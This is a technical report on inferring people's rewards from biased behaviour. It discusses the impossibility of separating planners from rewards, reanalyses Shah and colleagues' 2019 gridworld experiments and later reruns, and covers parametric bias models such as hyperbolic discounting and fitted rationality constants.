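| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | She dislikes everything she does |

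All three degenerate pairs in the table are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the shortest program that produces a compatible pair were a million bits long and the extra instructions took 200 bits, each degenerate pair would need at most 1,000,200 bits. The argument requires a programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly, as ordinary languages can.

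Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would recognise as reasonable is considerably more complex. Such a pair has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, and it depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and even within one person over time. Philosophers and economists have also searched for a simple way to separate wants from biases and have not found one.

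These are good reasons to think the reasonable pair is complex, but they don't show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it might be to simulate what the person wants and how she thinks. In that case, the degenerate pairs would have to contain the reasonable pair to produce the policy, and would be slightly longer.

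The sign flip is harder to rule out, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few instructions. If the reversal added ten bits, a prior that halves a pair's probability for each extra bit would make the true pair about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. But the proof establishes only that the two pairs are close in length, and the reversed pair could be shorter in a language with a built-in instruction for finding the lowest value and none for the highest.

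Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the planner that ignores the reward among the simplest. Limiting only the reward's complexity allows a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner in the second row. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex might still allow a mixture that uses one degenerate pair in some states and another elsewhere.

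Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

### The same planner in similar tasks

Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough to allow for unknown biases but strong enough to make the problem solvable. They first assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. For example, a commuter who underestimates traffic on one journey also underestimates it on similar ones.

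This assumption alone doesn't rule anything out, because a table with a separate entry for every task is technically a single planner. Filan asked Shah what the assumption meant in the code, and Shah said they used one neural network for all the tasks. He said neural networks tend towards simple functions, so using a single network acted roughly as a preference for simple planners. Shah and colleagues also added a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. A network with limited capacity can't easily memorise thousands of unrelated policies, so it has to find a rule that applies to many tasks.

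Shah thought some reliance on simplicity was unavoidable, since without it nobody could justify expecting the sun to shine tomorrow. That is reasonable and consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, which shows that simplicity alone is insufficient but leaves open whether it helps when combined with other assumptions.

Requiring the planner to be simple and the same in every task still allows two wrong explanations. The first reverses the sign of the reward and assumes a planner that minimises reward in every task. The second assumes a planner that looks only one step ahead and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest reward. If someone walks down a corridor to a goal, this planner reproduces her route when the inferred rewards rise from 1 to 5 along the way. It works on any map if the observer assigns lower rewards to cells that are a longer walk from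 the goal. But if the door to the goal were later locked, an assistant relying on those rewards would leave her standing beside it.

The assumption is most plausible for variations on one task, such as finding routes through different parts of a city. Shah and colleagues call it strong, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different areas of life. Someone may plan journeys well but save badly for retirement, so using a planner learned from her journeys to infer her goals from her savings would give the wrong answer.

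### Known rewards or near-optimal behaviour

To rule out the remaining explanations, Shah and colleagues add one of two further assumptions.

Methods that learn the bias and reward together may assume that the observer knows the reward in some tasks. If the observer knows that a person values the café and sees her walk there, a planner that minimises reward predicts the wrong direction. A planner that looks only one step ahead also fails, because it predicts that she will wander at random when the only goal is distant. A planner that ignores the reward fails if she behaves differently on the same map when the known reward changes. A more elaborate planner could still act correctly on the known tasks and perversely on the rest, so the observer still relies on simplicity and on the similarity of the tasks.

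Shah called this assumption unrealistic, but an experimenter can sometimes come close to satisfying it. Money is an imperfect reward because a second 100 dollars may matter less than the first. Filan described a method from microeconomics that pays people in lottery tickets instead. Two tickets double the chance of the prize, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one. However, this assumes that the person weighs probabilities correctly, and misjudging them is one of the biases the observer may want to learn. The observer must also assume that people plan in the laboratory as they do elsewhere.

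The alternative is to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This is weaker than the usual assumption of Boltzmann rationality, and it rules out a demonstrator who always takes the worst action. It is plausible for an experienced commuter choosing a route, but much less plausible for a beginner at chess. The assumption is most doubtful in difficult tasks, where help is also most useful.

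A demonstrator can lose very little reward and still reveal little about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines demonstrators who are still learning, including "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each state. An observer can learn how strongly they prefer it only if they choose the other actions at rates that reflect the strength of that preference, as Boltzmann-rational people do. Under assumptions of that kind, the paper bounds the error in the inferred reward, and the bounds depend on how often the learner visits each state. But the paper also notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which is unrealistic for someone who is still learning.

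Shah and colleagues are cautious about both additions. They write only that the resulting methods do not "obviously fail" because of the impossibility result.

### Learning the planner from known rewards

The algorithm for known rewards has two stages:

1. Collect the demonstrator's policies in tasks with known rewards.
2. Hold those rewards fixed and adjust the network's weights until it reproduces the policies.
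3. Freeze the weights, which now encode the demonstrator's biases.
4. In each remaining task, adjust the reward until the frozen network reproduces the demonstrator's policy there.

In a simple example, the planner's only adjustable number is the discount, and $\beta$ is 1 as before. In the task with a known reward, a person can take 1 now or 2 after one step. She waits half the time, so the two options are worth the same to her and her discount is 0.5. The observer keeps this discount fixed for a new task, in which the person can take 1 now or an unknown $y$ after one step. She waits 69 per cent of the time, so $0.5y - 1 = 0.8$ and $y$ is 3.6. An observer who assumed a discount of 0.9 would have concluded that $y$ was 2.

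One known task is enough here because the planner has only one unknown. A neural network has far more, and Shah and colleagues trained theirs on 7,000 policies with known rewards before inferring the rewards behind another 1,000. The known tasks also have to reveal the bias. If a person was never tempted in them, the network couldn't learn how she responds to temptation.

### Starting from an optimal planner

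When the observer knows none of the rewards, the algorithm begins with the procedure described earlier for a demonstrator who plans optimally:

1. Train the network on simulated optimal behaviour, freeze it, and infer a reward for each of the demonstrator's tasks.
2. Unfreeze the network and adjust its weights and all the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's policies better.
3. Keep the rewards.

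Step 1 infers rewards by assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. Step 2 lets the planner learn biases where that assumption fits badly. Because step 2 no longer freezes the planner, the algorithm relies on its starting point to keep the planner from being distorted. When Shah and colleagues skipped step 1, the inferred rewards were almost worthless.

Suppose the same reward $y$ is one step away from one cell and two steps away from another, and a person in either cell can instead take a reward of 1 immediately. Her true discount is 0.5 and $y$ is 3.6, so she waits 69 per cent of the time in the nearer cell and 48 per cent in the further one. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 and fits only the reward gets $y = 1.58$, which predicts 60 and 57 per cent. Fitting the discount and the reward together recovers the true values, 0.5 and 3.6, the only pair that matches both cells exactly.

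This works because the planner can represent only one kind of bias, a constant discount. If the planner can instead weight each delay separately, with $d_1$ for one step and $d_2$ for two, a perfect fit requires only that $d_1 y = 1.8$ and $d_2 y = 0.9$. Every positive $y$ then has a pair of weights that fits, and where training starts determines which $y$ the observer finds. A flexible planner is useful because the observer doesn't know the bias in advance, but the more flexible the planner is, the more the answer depends on where training starts.

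The starting point gives some protection against the sign flip. If a single number $\beta$ controls whether the planner seeks or avoids reward, moving from 1 to −1 means passing through 0, where every choice is random. Random choices fit the demonstrations worse than the optimal planner did at the start, so gradient descent in small steps will not cross that point. A network has many weights and may be able to reach the flipped solution without passing through random choice, so this argument explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will.

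### Initialisation or a penalty

Filan objected that initialisation is a strange way to express the belief that people are nearly optimal. The strength of that belief then depends on the length of training and the size of each update, which are unrelated to how rational people are. A short run leaves the planner close to optimal, while a long one may take it much further away.

He suggested penalising the planner's distance from the optimal weights instead. If $\theta_{\text{opt}}$ holds the weights of a network trained to plan optimally, the observer would minimise

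$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi_D\big) + \lambda\,\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{opt}}\rVert^2$$

where $W$, $R$ and $\Pi_D$ are the demonstrator's world models, rewards and policies, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a very high $\lambda$ the planner stays optimal and the reward has to explain every mistake. At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty disappears and the impossibility result applies in full. The penalty that Shah and colleagues placed on the size of the weights has a different effect. It pulls the weights towards zero, and a value iteration network with all its weights at zero gives every action the same value and so chooses at random.

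Shah replied that initialisation was the first approach he thought of and that it had seemed to work reasonably well. He had not considered a penalty, but agreed that it would be easier to control and seemed better. He was less keen on a fully Bayesian method, because the observer would have to design a space of possible planners. Filan pointed out that a penalty is already implicitly Bayesian, since it is equivalent to a bell-shaped prior centred on the optimal weights. Shah suspected that initialisation also amounts to some prior, given the other training settings.

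The choice affects the estimate of $y$ in the example with separate weights for each delay. The optimal planner's weights are 0.9 and 0.81, and the observer's initial estimate is 1.58. If training then runs to convergence in very small steps, the estimate depends on how fast the reward changes relative to the planner. It stays at 1.58 if only the planner changes, reaches 1.61 if both change at the same rate, and reaches 1.66 if the reward changes much faster. With a penalty, the estimate depends only on $\lambda$, not on these rates. It is 1.58 when the penalty is very strong and 1.72 when it is very weak.

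All these estimates are far from the true value of 3.6. The person discounts steeply, and both methods favor explanations in which she is close to an optimal planner. A penalty makes the assumption of near-optimality easier to control, but can't correct it when it is false. The distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of bias. With the weakest penalty, the nearest perfect fit has $d_1 = 1.04$, which implies that the person values a reward slightly more if she has to wait a step for it.

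In this example, a known reward helps more than either method. If the observer also sees the person wait half the time for a reward of 2 one step away, $d_1$ must be 0.5 and $y$ must be 3.6. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help a lot in his experiments too, and was surprised by how little they helped.

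## What the neural planner cost in the 2019 gridworld experiments

Known rewards helped little in the 2019 experiments, in which Shah and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on simulated demonstrators. They concluded that learning the planner can beat a wrong assumption about the demonstrator, but that "this benefit is dwarfed by the loss" from using a neural planner instead of an exact one. Their full scores support that conclusion for demonstrators whose choices contain no noise, but don't settle it for noisy demonstrators, because the only exact planner they tested was meant to model someone who plans optimally.

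### Grids and demonstrators

Each task was a randomly generated 14-by-14 map with positive or negative rewards on seven squares. Shah and colleagues kept at least half of the map free of walls and made sure the demonstrator could reach all seven reward squares from her starting square. She could move in four directions or stay put, but a move sometimes sent her sideways instead. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark in *Supervised Reward Inference* and reported more of its settings. In their version, moves fail with a probability of 0.2, the discount factor is 0.95, and every action except staying put carries a penalty of 0.01.

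The neural planner was a value iteration network with ten passes, which Shah later thought was probably too few to match value iteration exactly.

The experiments used twelve demonstrators, two versions each of six planners. One planner was optimal, and the other five had the biases described earlier: naive and sophisticated discounting, myopia, overconfidence and underconfidence. Shah and colleagues produced overconfidence and underconfidence by changing the transition probabilities used in planning, and the other three biases by changing value iteration itself. One version of each planner always took the action with the highest value, and the other sampled actions from a Boltzmann distribution based on the same values.

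For every map, the observer saw the demonstrator's complete policy, including what she would do on squares she would never reach. A real observer sees much less. For example, if the demonstrator gives in to a small reward near the start, a real observer never sees where she would have gone from the squares beyond it.

The observer had 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 of them, using tasks with known rewards, and inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. Algorithm 2, which starts from an optimal planner, had no known rewards, but it also trained on 7,000 simulated policies from an optimal agent. Shah and colleagues averaged all results over ten runs with different random seeds.

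They compared these algorithms with two networks of the same design that did not learn from the demonstrator. One learned to imitate an optimal agent and the other a Boltzmann-rational agent, and the observer then inferred rewards through the frozen network. Because every method used the same kind of network, any difference comes from learning the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming one. The "Boltzmann" method in these results is therefore only a network's imitation of Boltzmann rationality. Shah told Filan that an observer who simply wanted to assume Boltzmann rationality wouldn't need the network and would do better without it.

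### What the reward score measures

Shah and colleagues scored an inferred reward by using an exact planner to find the optimal policy for it, then measuring how much of the true reward that policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Because this planner was exact, a network's errors affect the score only through the reward it helped to infer. The positive and negative rewards were roughly balanced, so planning with a random reward earns about zero on average. A policy that goes to squares with negative true reward can score below zero.

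Filan suggested that this was a strict test, though he added that on a small grid, planning with a slightly wrong reward should obtain only slightly less than the maximum. Shah thought it was strict in some ways and lenient in others. The result depended most on whether the observer had found the square with the highest reward, because the best policy is usually to go there and stay. The other rewards mattered less, mainly when the demonstrator could collect one on the way.

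Suppose the best square pays 10 for every step spent there and another pays 8. An observer who infers a reward of 10 for the best square and 0 everywhere else can score close to 100 per cent, despite being wrong about the other six reward squares. An observer who gets all seven nearly right but infers a slightly higher reward for the 8 square than for the 10 square scores about 80 per cent if the two squares are equally far away. If the best square became unreachable, only the second observer would know where to go next.

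Distance can also change which square is best. With a discount of 0.95 and no failed moves, staying on a square with a reward of 6 one step away is worth slightly more than staying on one with a reward of 10 twelve steps away. Shah mentioned this possibility too, but couldn't remember whether it arose in the final experiments.

### The headline result

To measure how much the network's approximations lowered performance, Shah and colleagues replaced the network with soft value iteration, an exact planner, and inferred rewards for the optimal demonstrator. The exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, compared with 86.9 for Algorithm 1 and 86.2 for Algorithm 2. The reported margins were 0.1 points for the exact planner and 1.6 for each algorithm, so chance can't explain the exact planner's lead.

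The figure of 86.2 per cent for Algorithm 2 does not match the paper's full results. Algorithm 2 adjusts the planner and the rewards together, and the full results give 88.5 per cent for that method. The 86.2 belongs to coordinate ascent, a variant that adjusts them in turn. If the full results are right, the neural planner lowered Algorithm 2's score by 9.6 points instead of 11.9. The table below uses the joint version. Its three rows of averages weight each demonstrator equally, and the averages for demonstrators with and without noise were calculated for this report from the published scores.

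| Demonstrator | Exact planner | Network trained on optimal behaviour | Network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1 | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive | 96.1 | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Sophisticated | 96.7 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| Myopic | 87.5 | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 97.5 | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
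| Underconfident | 98.9 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| **Average without noise** | 95.8 | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Noisy optimal | 8.7 | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive | 47.7 | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 48.0 | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 83.4 | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy overconfident | 8.7 | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Noisy underconfident | 92.1 | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
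| **Average with noise** | 48.1 | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 |
| **Average of all twelve** | 71.9 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The table also provides a rough check on chance variation. For the optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 1 and the network trained on optimal behaviour both learn from optimal policies, so they should score about the same. They differ by 0.4 points. For the noisy optimal demonstrator, Algorithm 1 and the network trained on Boltzmann behaviour should also score about the same, and they differ by 0.7 points.

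### Demonstrators without noise

Comparing the exact planner with the network trained on optimal behaviour gives the cleanest measure of planner error, because both assume that the demonstrator is optimal and they differ mainly in how accurately they plan. Over the six demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averaged 95.8 per cent and the network 86.6, so approximate planning lowered the average by 9.2 points. The loss was between 9 and 11 points for every demonstrator except the myopic one, where it was 4.7.

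Learning the bias recovered none of this loss. Algorithm 1 also averaged 86.6 per cent, gaining between 4 and 5 points on the naive and sophisticated demonstrators but losing 5.4 on the overconfident one. Algorithm 2 averaged 0.4 points more than the network that assumed optimality, a difference no larger than that between two nearly identical procedures.

Both algorithms also had very little to gain, since the exact planner ignored all five biases and still averaged 95 per cent on the biased demonstrators. It did slightly better on the underconfident demonstrator than on the optimal one. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes optimality can work out where it is. An overconfident person who walks too close to a hazard still walks to her favourite square. The observer may underestimate how much she dislikes the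 hazard, but this lowers the score only slightly if the best route doesn't cross it.

Myopia is the exception because a demonstrator who can't see a distant reward doesn't walk towards it, so her choices don't show where the best square is when she is far from it. The exact planner scored 87.5 per cent on this demonstrator, about 10 points below its average on the other four biased demonstrators.

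The noise-free half of the experiment is therefore a good test of planner error but a weak test of learning biases. A learned bias could have helped more if the score had also depended on the sizes of the smaller rewards, or on how the inferred reward performed after the best square closed.

### Demonstrators with noise

When the demonstrators chose at random in proportion to their values, the exact planner's average fell to 48.1 per cent. It scored 8.7 per cent for the noisy optimal demonstrator, little better than a random guess. The network trained on optimal behaviour averaged 47.4 per cent. With both planners so wrong about the demonstrator, the exact planner's average was only 0.7 points higher than the network's, compared with 9.2 points without noise.

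Algorithm 1 averaged 92.5 per cent on the same demonstrators, better than it did without noise. Five of the six became easier to learn from when their choices varied, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that random choices can reveal how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Its scores of 98.5 and 98.8 on the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators are close to the exact planner's best result in the table. The loss from using a ten-pass network therefore depends on the behaviour it learns from, and isn't always 10 points.

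The exact planner's collapse is harder to explain than it looks, because soft value iteration already predicts random choices. Shah and colleagues do not state the planner's rationality constant, but a wrong constant alone should only rescale the inferred reward, without changing which square is best.

There was another mismatch, however. The noisy demonstrators worked out their values without expecting to choose at random and added the randomness only when they acted, whereas soft value iteration treats future variety as a benefit. The effect is easy to calculate for the noisy optimal demonstrator if both planners have the same discount and a rationality constant of 1, and if the reward depends only on the square. Let $W_a(s)$ be the discounted average value of the squares that action $a$ leads to from square $s$, as the demonstrator computes it. The exact planner then reproduces her policy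 perfectly when the inferred reward is

$$\hat r(s) = r(s) - \Big[\log\sum_a e^{W_a(s)} - \max_a W_a(s)\Big]$$

The bracket is close to 0 where one action is much better than the others, and rises to $\ln 5$, or 1.61, where all five are equally good. The observer therefore underestimates the reward on squares where the demonstrator has no strong preference. But the demonstrator usually has a strong preference on the best square, since leaving it means giving up its reward, so this error shouldn't normally prevent the observer from identifying that square.

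Something else probably contributed, such as a search for the reward that stopped too early or a setting that the paper leaves out. It is also puzzling that the exact planner scored 8.7 per cent on the noisy optimal demonstrator but 92.1 per cent on the noisy underconfident one, who had a bias as well as noise. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

Whether the loss from neural planning dwarfs the gain from learning the bias depends on what the observer would otherwise have assumed.

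An observer who doesn't know whether the demonstrator is noisy has to choose one assumption for all twelve demonstrators. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gives an average of 79.7 per cent, and assuming optimality gives 67.0. Algorithm 1 averages 89.5, which is 9.8 points better than the first and 22.5 better than the second. Its headline loss from neural planning was 11.2 points, so the first gain is slightly smaller than that loss and the second is about twice as large.

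An observer who knows which demonstrators are noisy can use the network trained on optimal behaviour for the six without noise and the one trained on Boltzmann behaviour for the rest. This choice averages 85.7 per cent. Over this baseline, Algorithm 1 gains only 3.8 points and Algorithm 2 only 0.7, both well below the loss from neural planning. Shah and colleagues similarly say that the learning methods tend to match the better of the two assumptions.

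The claim that the loss is much larger than the gain is therefore reasonable for someone who already understands the noise. It also assumes that an exact planner would keep its advantage with noisy demonstrators, which Shah and colleagues did not test. They did not try ordinary value iteration followed by Boltzmann choice, the method that the noisy optimal demonstrator used. This method would probably have scored well on that demonstrator, because a network that imitated it scored 90.7 per cent and an exact version would have had no planner error. Its performance on the noisy naive and sophisticated demonstrators is less certain, because the same network scored only 77.3 and 74.5 per cent on them, and planner error may not account for all of the shortfall.

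Across all twelve demonstrators, the only exact planner in the results averaged 71.9 per cent, 17.6 points below Algorithm 1. The exact planner inferred rewards better than the neural ones when its model of the demonstrator's noise was roughly correct, and a citation of that result is incomplete without this condition.

### Where known rewards helped

Although Algorithm 1 had known rewards, it averaged only 3.1 points more than Algorithm 2. Shah told Filan that Algorithm 1 did a lot better in two conditions and slightly worse in a couple of others.

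Algorithm 1 led by 22.7 points on the noisy naive demonstrator and by 21.8 points on the noisy sophisticated one. On the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 led by an average of 0.7 points. Shah and colleagues attribute Algorithm 2's good results to its starting point, since most of the demonstrators were close to optimal and Algorithm 1 did not use that fact.

Starting near optimality didn't help enough with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters. Algorithm 2 with joint training scored 75.8 and 77.0 per cent on them, about the same as the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality, while the network trained on the same kind of demonstrator pursuing known rewards came close to a perfect score. Coordinate ascent scored higher than joint training on both, at 82.5 and 80.1 per cent, although joint training was better on average over all twelve demonstrators.

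### Good predictions from worthless rewards

When Shah and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point, joint training averaged 2.6 per cent across the twelve demonstrators and coordinate ascent averaged −3.9 per cent.

Judging by these scores, the inferred rewards were probably largely unrelated to the true ones, rather than reversed. If the observer had inferred a fully reversed reward, planning with it would have led to the worst square and scored far below zero. An even mixture of correct and reversed runs would average about zero, but individual runs would then vary widely, and the reported margins are only a few points.

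Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions. They kept the rewards the same, moved the walls and asked each inferred planner and reward, used together, to predict what the demonstrator would do. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Reward score | Actions predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
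| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Algorithm 1 | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Algorithm 2 | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Coordinate ascent, no optimal start | −4.2% | 63.0% |
| Joint training, no optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method that learned the best reward predicted actions worst. Joint training without the optimal start made the best predictions, although the reward it learned was almost worthless. It also predicted actions best for the other eleven demonstrators.

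A network that learns the planner and the reward together can learn a reward that works only with its own planner. For example, it might assign a low reward to the demonstrator's destination and learn to move towards that low value whenever it appears in a certain pattern. The pair still predicts her route after someone moves the walls, because the destination is still marked the same way and the planner still responds to it the same way. An optimal planner that maximizes the same reward goes somewhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result allows for such pairs, and ordinary training found them in these experiments. Anyone who checked only whether the predictions held up on new maps would have preferred the worthless reward.

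The exact planner's 25.7 per cent accuracy needs a different explanation. There were five possible actions, so random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and the exact planner scored only 20.4 per cent on the myopic demonstrator. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult, but this affects every method. They may have measured accuracy by the probability the planner gave to the demonstrator's action. A soft planner can rank the actions correctly and still give them similar probabilities. If the best action is worth 0.32 more than each of the other four, the planner chooses it about 26 per cent of the time. A reward with such small differences would still lead an optimal planner to the right square.

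One column of the reward scores looks like a mistake. For joint training without the optimal start, the paper reports 2.6 per cent, with a margin of 3.7, for all twelve demonstrators, although rewards inferred from twelve different sets of behaviour should not have identical scores. An error in calculating or copying the scores seems more likely than rewards that stayed at their random starting values. Unchanged rewards would also produce matching scores, but they would have given the network almost no information about where the demonstrator was heading, and it could hardly have predicted 72.4 per cent of her actions.

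The main finding doesn't depend on that column. The scores for coordinate ascent do vary between demonstrators, from −8.7 to −0.8 per cent, but they are just as poor. Yet coordinate ascent's predictions for the optimal demonstrator were about as accurate as those of Algorithm 1, whose reward was far better.

### Repetitions since 2019

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the benchmark with the value iteration network's original code and 30 runs instead of ten. They kept the total of 8,000 tasks for Algorithm 1 but set aside 2,000 of those with known rewards to check the training, which left 5,000 for learning the planner.

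Schwarzer and colleagues also added their own method, which has no planner. It is an image-processing network that takes the demonstrator's policy and a map of the walls and returns a reward for every square. Like Algorithm 1, it learns from policies with known rewards, but it learns to map policies directly to rewards. It matched or beat Algorithm 1 on all twelve demonstrators, and they describe its scores as close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator.

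If a network can recover nearly all of the reward from these policies, even the noisy policies must contain enough information to recover it. Algorithm 1 therefore lost its points in learning the planner or in searching for a reward through it. Schwarzer and colleagues conjecture the same.

Their network also had an advantage unrelated to planning. It trained on thousands of true reward maps, so it could learn that only seven squares on each map have a reward. The search in the 2019 experiments could assign any number to any square, with no penalty for unlikely combinations. The exact planner still reached 98.1 per cent on the optimal demonstrator without that knowledge, so it can't be essential.

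The direct method works only if the observer has many tasks with known rewards and the demonstrator behaves the same way in new tasks. Algorithm 1 has similar requirements, but Algorithm 2 needs no known rewards, so it is still relevant when none are available.

The rerun by Schwarzer and colleagues does not fill the main gaps in the 2019 evidence. They did not include an exact planner, so there is still no score for one that models the noisy demonstrators correctly. They also kept the original ten-pass design for Algorithm 1. Several networks have since outperformed the value iteration network at finding paths, but no one appears to have published a repetition of the experiments with a stronger neural planner.

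No one appears to have repeated the experiment with human demonstrators. Shah and colleagues used simulated ones because they needed to know the true rewards and collect a lot of data. Each map has at least 98 open squares, so 8,000 complete policies contain more than 780,000 decisions, all from a single demonstrator whose biases never change.

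## Describing the bias with a few parameters

Algorithm 1 needed thousands of policies because its network started with no description of the biases it might find. An observer who has some idea of the bias can use a planner of known form and fit only a few parameters. These might describe how steeply the demonstrator discounts, how far she misjudges the odds, which objects she overlooks or how randomly she chooses. Economists have a similar aim. Rawat and Rust describe their field as inferring a person's discount factor and beliefs about the world as well as the reward.

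The impossibility result still holds, so the chosen form has to supply the missing assumptions. For example, if every planner in the family seeks reward, the observer can no longer explain the behaviour by reversing the reward.

### Discount curves and false beliefs

With a single number, $k$, hyperbolic discounting can explain why a person who plans to wait for 110 dollars on day 31 takes 100 dollars on day 30 instead. A reward of $y$ after a delay of $t$ is worth

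$$\frac{y}{1+kt}$$

If $k$ is 0.2 per day, the 100 dollars are worth 14.3 today and the 110 dollars 15.3, so the person plans to wait. On day 30 the 100 dollars are worth 100 and the 110 dollars only 91.7, so she takes the smaller sum. Any $k$ above 0.1 produces this reversal.

To use this curve in a planner, the observer has to keep track of the delay $d$ since the moment of planning:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,Q_{d+1}(s',a')$$

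Here $a'$ is the action the person expects to take in the next state. A naive person expects her later self to share her present view, so $a'$ is the action with the highest $Q_{d+1}$. A sophisticated person knows that her later self will count delays from zero again, so $a'$ is the action with the highest $Q_0$.

Other biases change the transition probabilities that the person plans with. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulate optimism and pessimism with one number, $\tau$:

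$$\tilde T(s'|s,a) \propto T(s'|s,a)\,e^{\tau\,[\,r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\,]}$$

Suppose a move leads with equal probability to an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0. At $\tau = 0.1$, the person believes the good outcome has a 73 per cent chance. A negative $\tau$ makes her pessimistic.

An observer who doesn't account for a person's false belief may infer a reward that the person doesn't have. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wrongly thinks that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, close to a treasure. She therefore prefers to see it go left, and an observer who assumes that her belief is correct infers a large reward on the left.

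### Fitting the degree of randomness

The simplest parameter is the rationality constant $\beta$, which Ghosal and colleagues call the rationality coefficient. For a choice from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of options, the Boltzmann rule becomes

$$P(c\,|\,r,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

For a demonstration, the observer applies the same formula to each action, with soft $Q$ values in place of $r(c)$. Many studies simply set $\beta$ to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead ask the person to pursue a known reward $r'$ and fit $\beta$ to her choice $c_h$:

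$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_\beta \Big[\beta\, r'(c_h) - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r'(c)}\Big]$$

If she picks a reward of 2 over a reward of 1 in 62 of 100 trials, for example, the estimate is 0.49.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 grids with squares of four colours, where the reward gave each colour a value. The observer collected five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards to fit $\beta$, then five more to choose among 1,000 candidates for an unknown reward. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, choices between two routes, or decisions about when to stop a robot. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means planning with the inferred reward is as good as planning with the true one, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random.

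When the simulated person was much more random than $\beta = 1$ implies, the fitted value led to far lower regret than the default and about the same regret as the true value. When she was less random than $\beta = 1$ implies, the default raised regret only slightly but made the inferred numbers less accurate.

These results are compatible with the earlier finding that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in $\beta$, because that finding assumes the observer can rescale the reward, and here all the candidates had the same overall size. The observer also had very little feedback, so overestimating $\beta$ could make a single slip look decisive. Suppose that only two rewards are possible, one in which the park is better than the café by 1 and one in which the café is better by 1. The person prefers the park but picks the café by mistake. An observer who considers the two rewards equally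 likely beforehand and assumes $\beta = 0.5$ becomes 62 per cent confident that she prefers the café. An observer who assumes $\beta = 10$ becomes 99.995 per cent confident.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that after any suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They advise guessing low when $\beta$ is uncertain. They also argue that a low guess is safe with a perfectly rational person, because the true reward then has the highest likelihood at every $\beta$, but their proof omits the sum in the denominator of the choice probability. When the sum is included, a reward that favours the person's choice more strongly than the true one can have a higher likelihood. The case for guessing low therefore rests on the simulations and on the danger of overestimating $\beta$.

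### When the person is biased as well as noisy

Ghosal and colleagues also fitted $\beta$ to people whose choices it could not fully describe. Some were myopic, with a lower discount factor, and some were optimistic or pessimistic. Others had what they call an extremal bias, which makes a person focus on the most intense moment of an experience:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,\max\big\{r(s,a),\;(1-\alpha)\,r(s,a)+\alpha V(s')\big\}$$

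As $\alpha$ approaches 1, she cares only about the highest reward she will receive at any single step.

For demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ reduced the regret for the myopic and extremal people but not for the optimistic ones. When a person was both myopic and extremal, the average regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 for an observer who knew the exact biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so chance could explain the difference between 0.11 and 0.05 but is unlikely to explain the improvement over the default.

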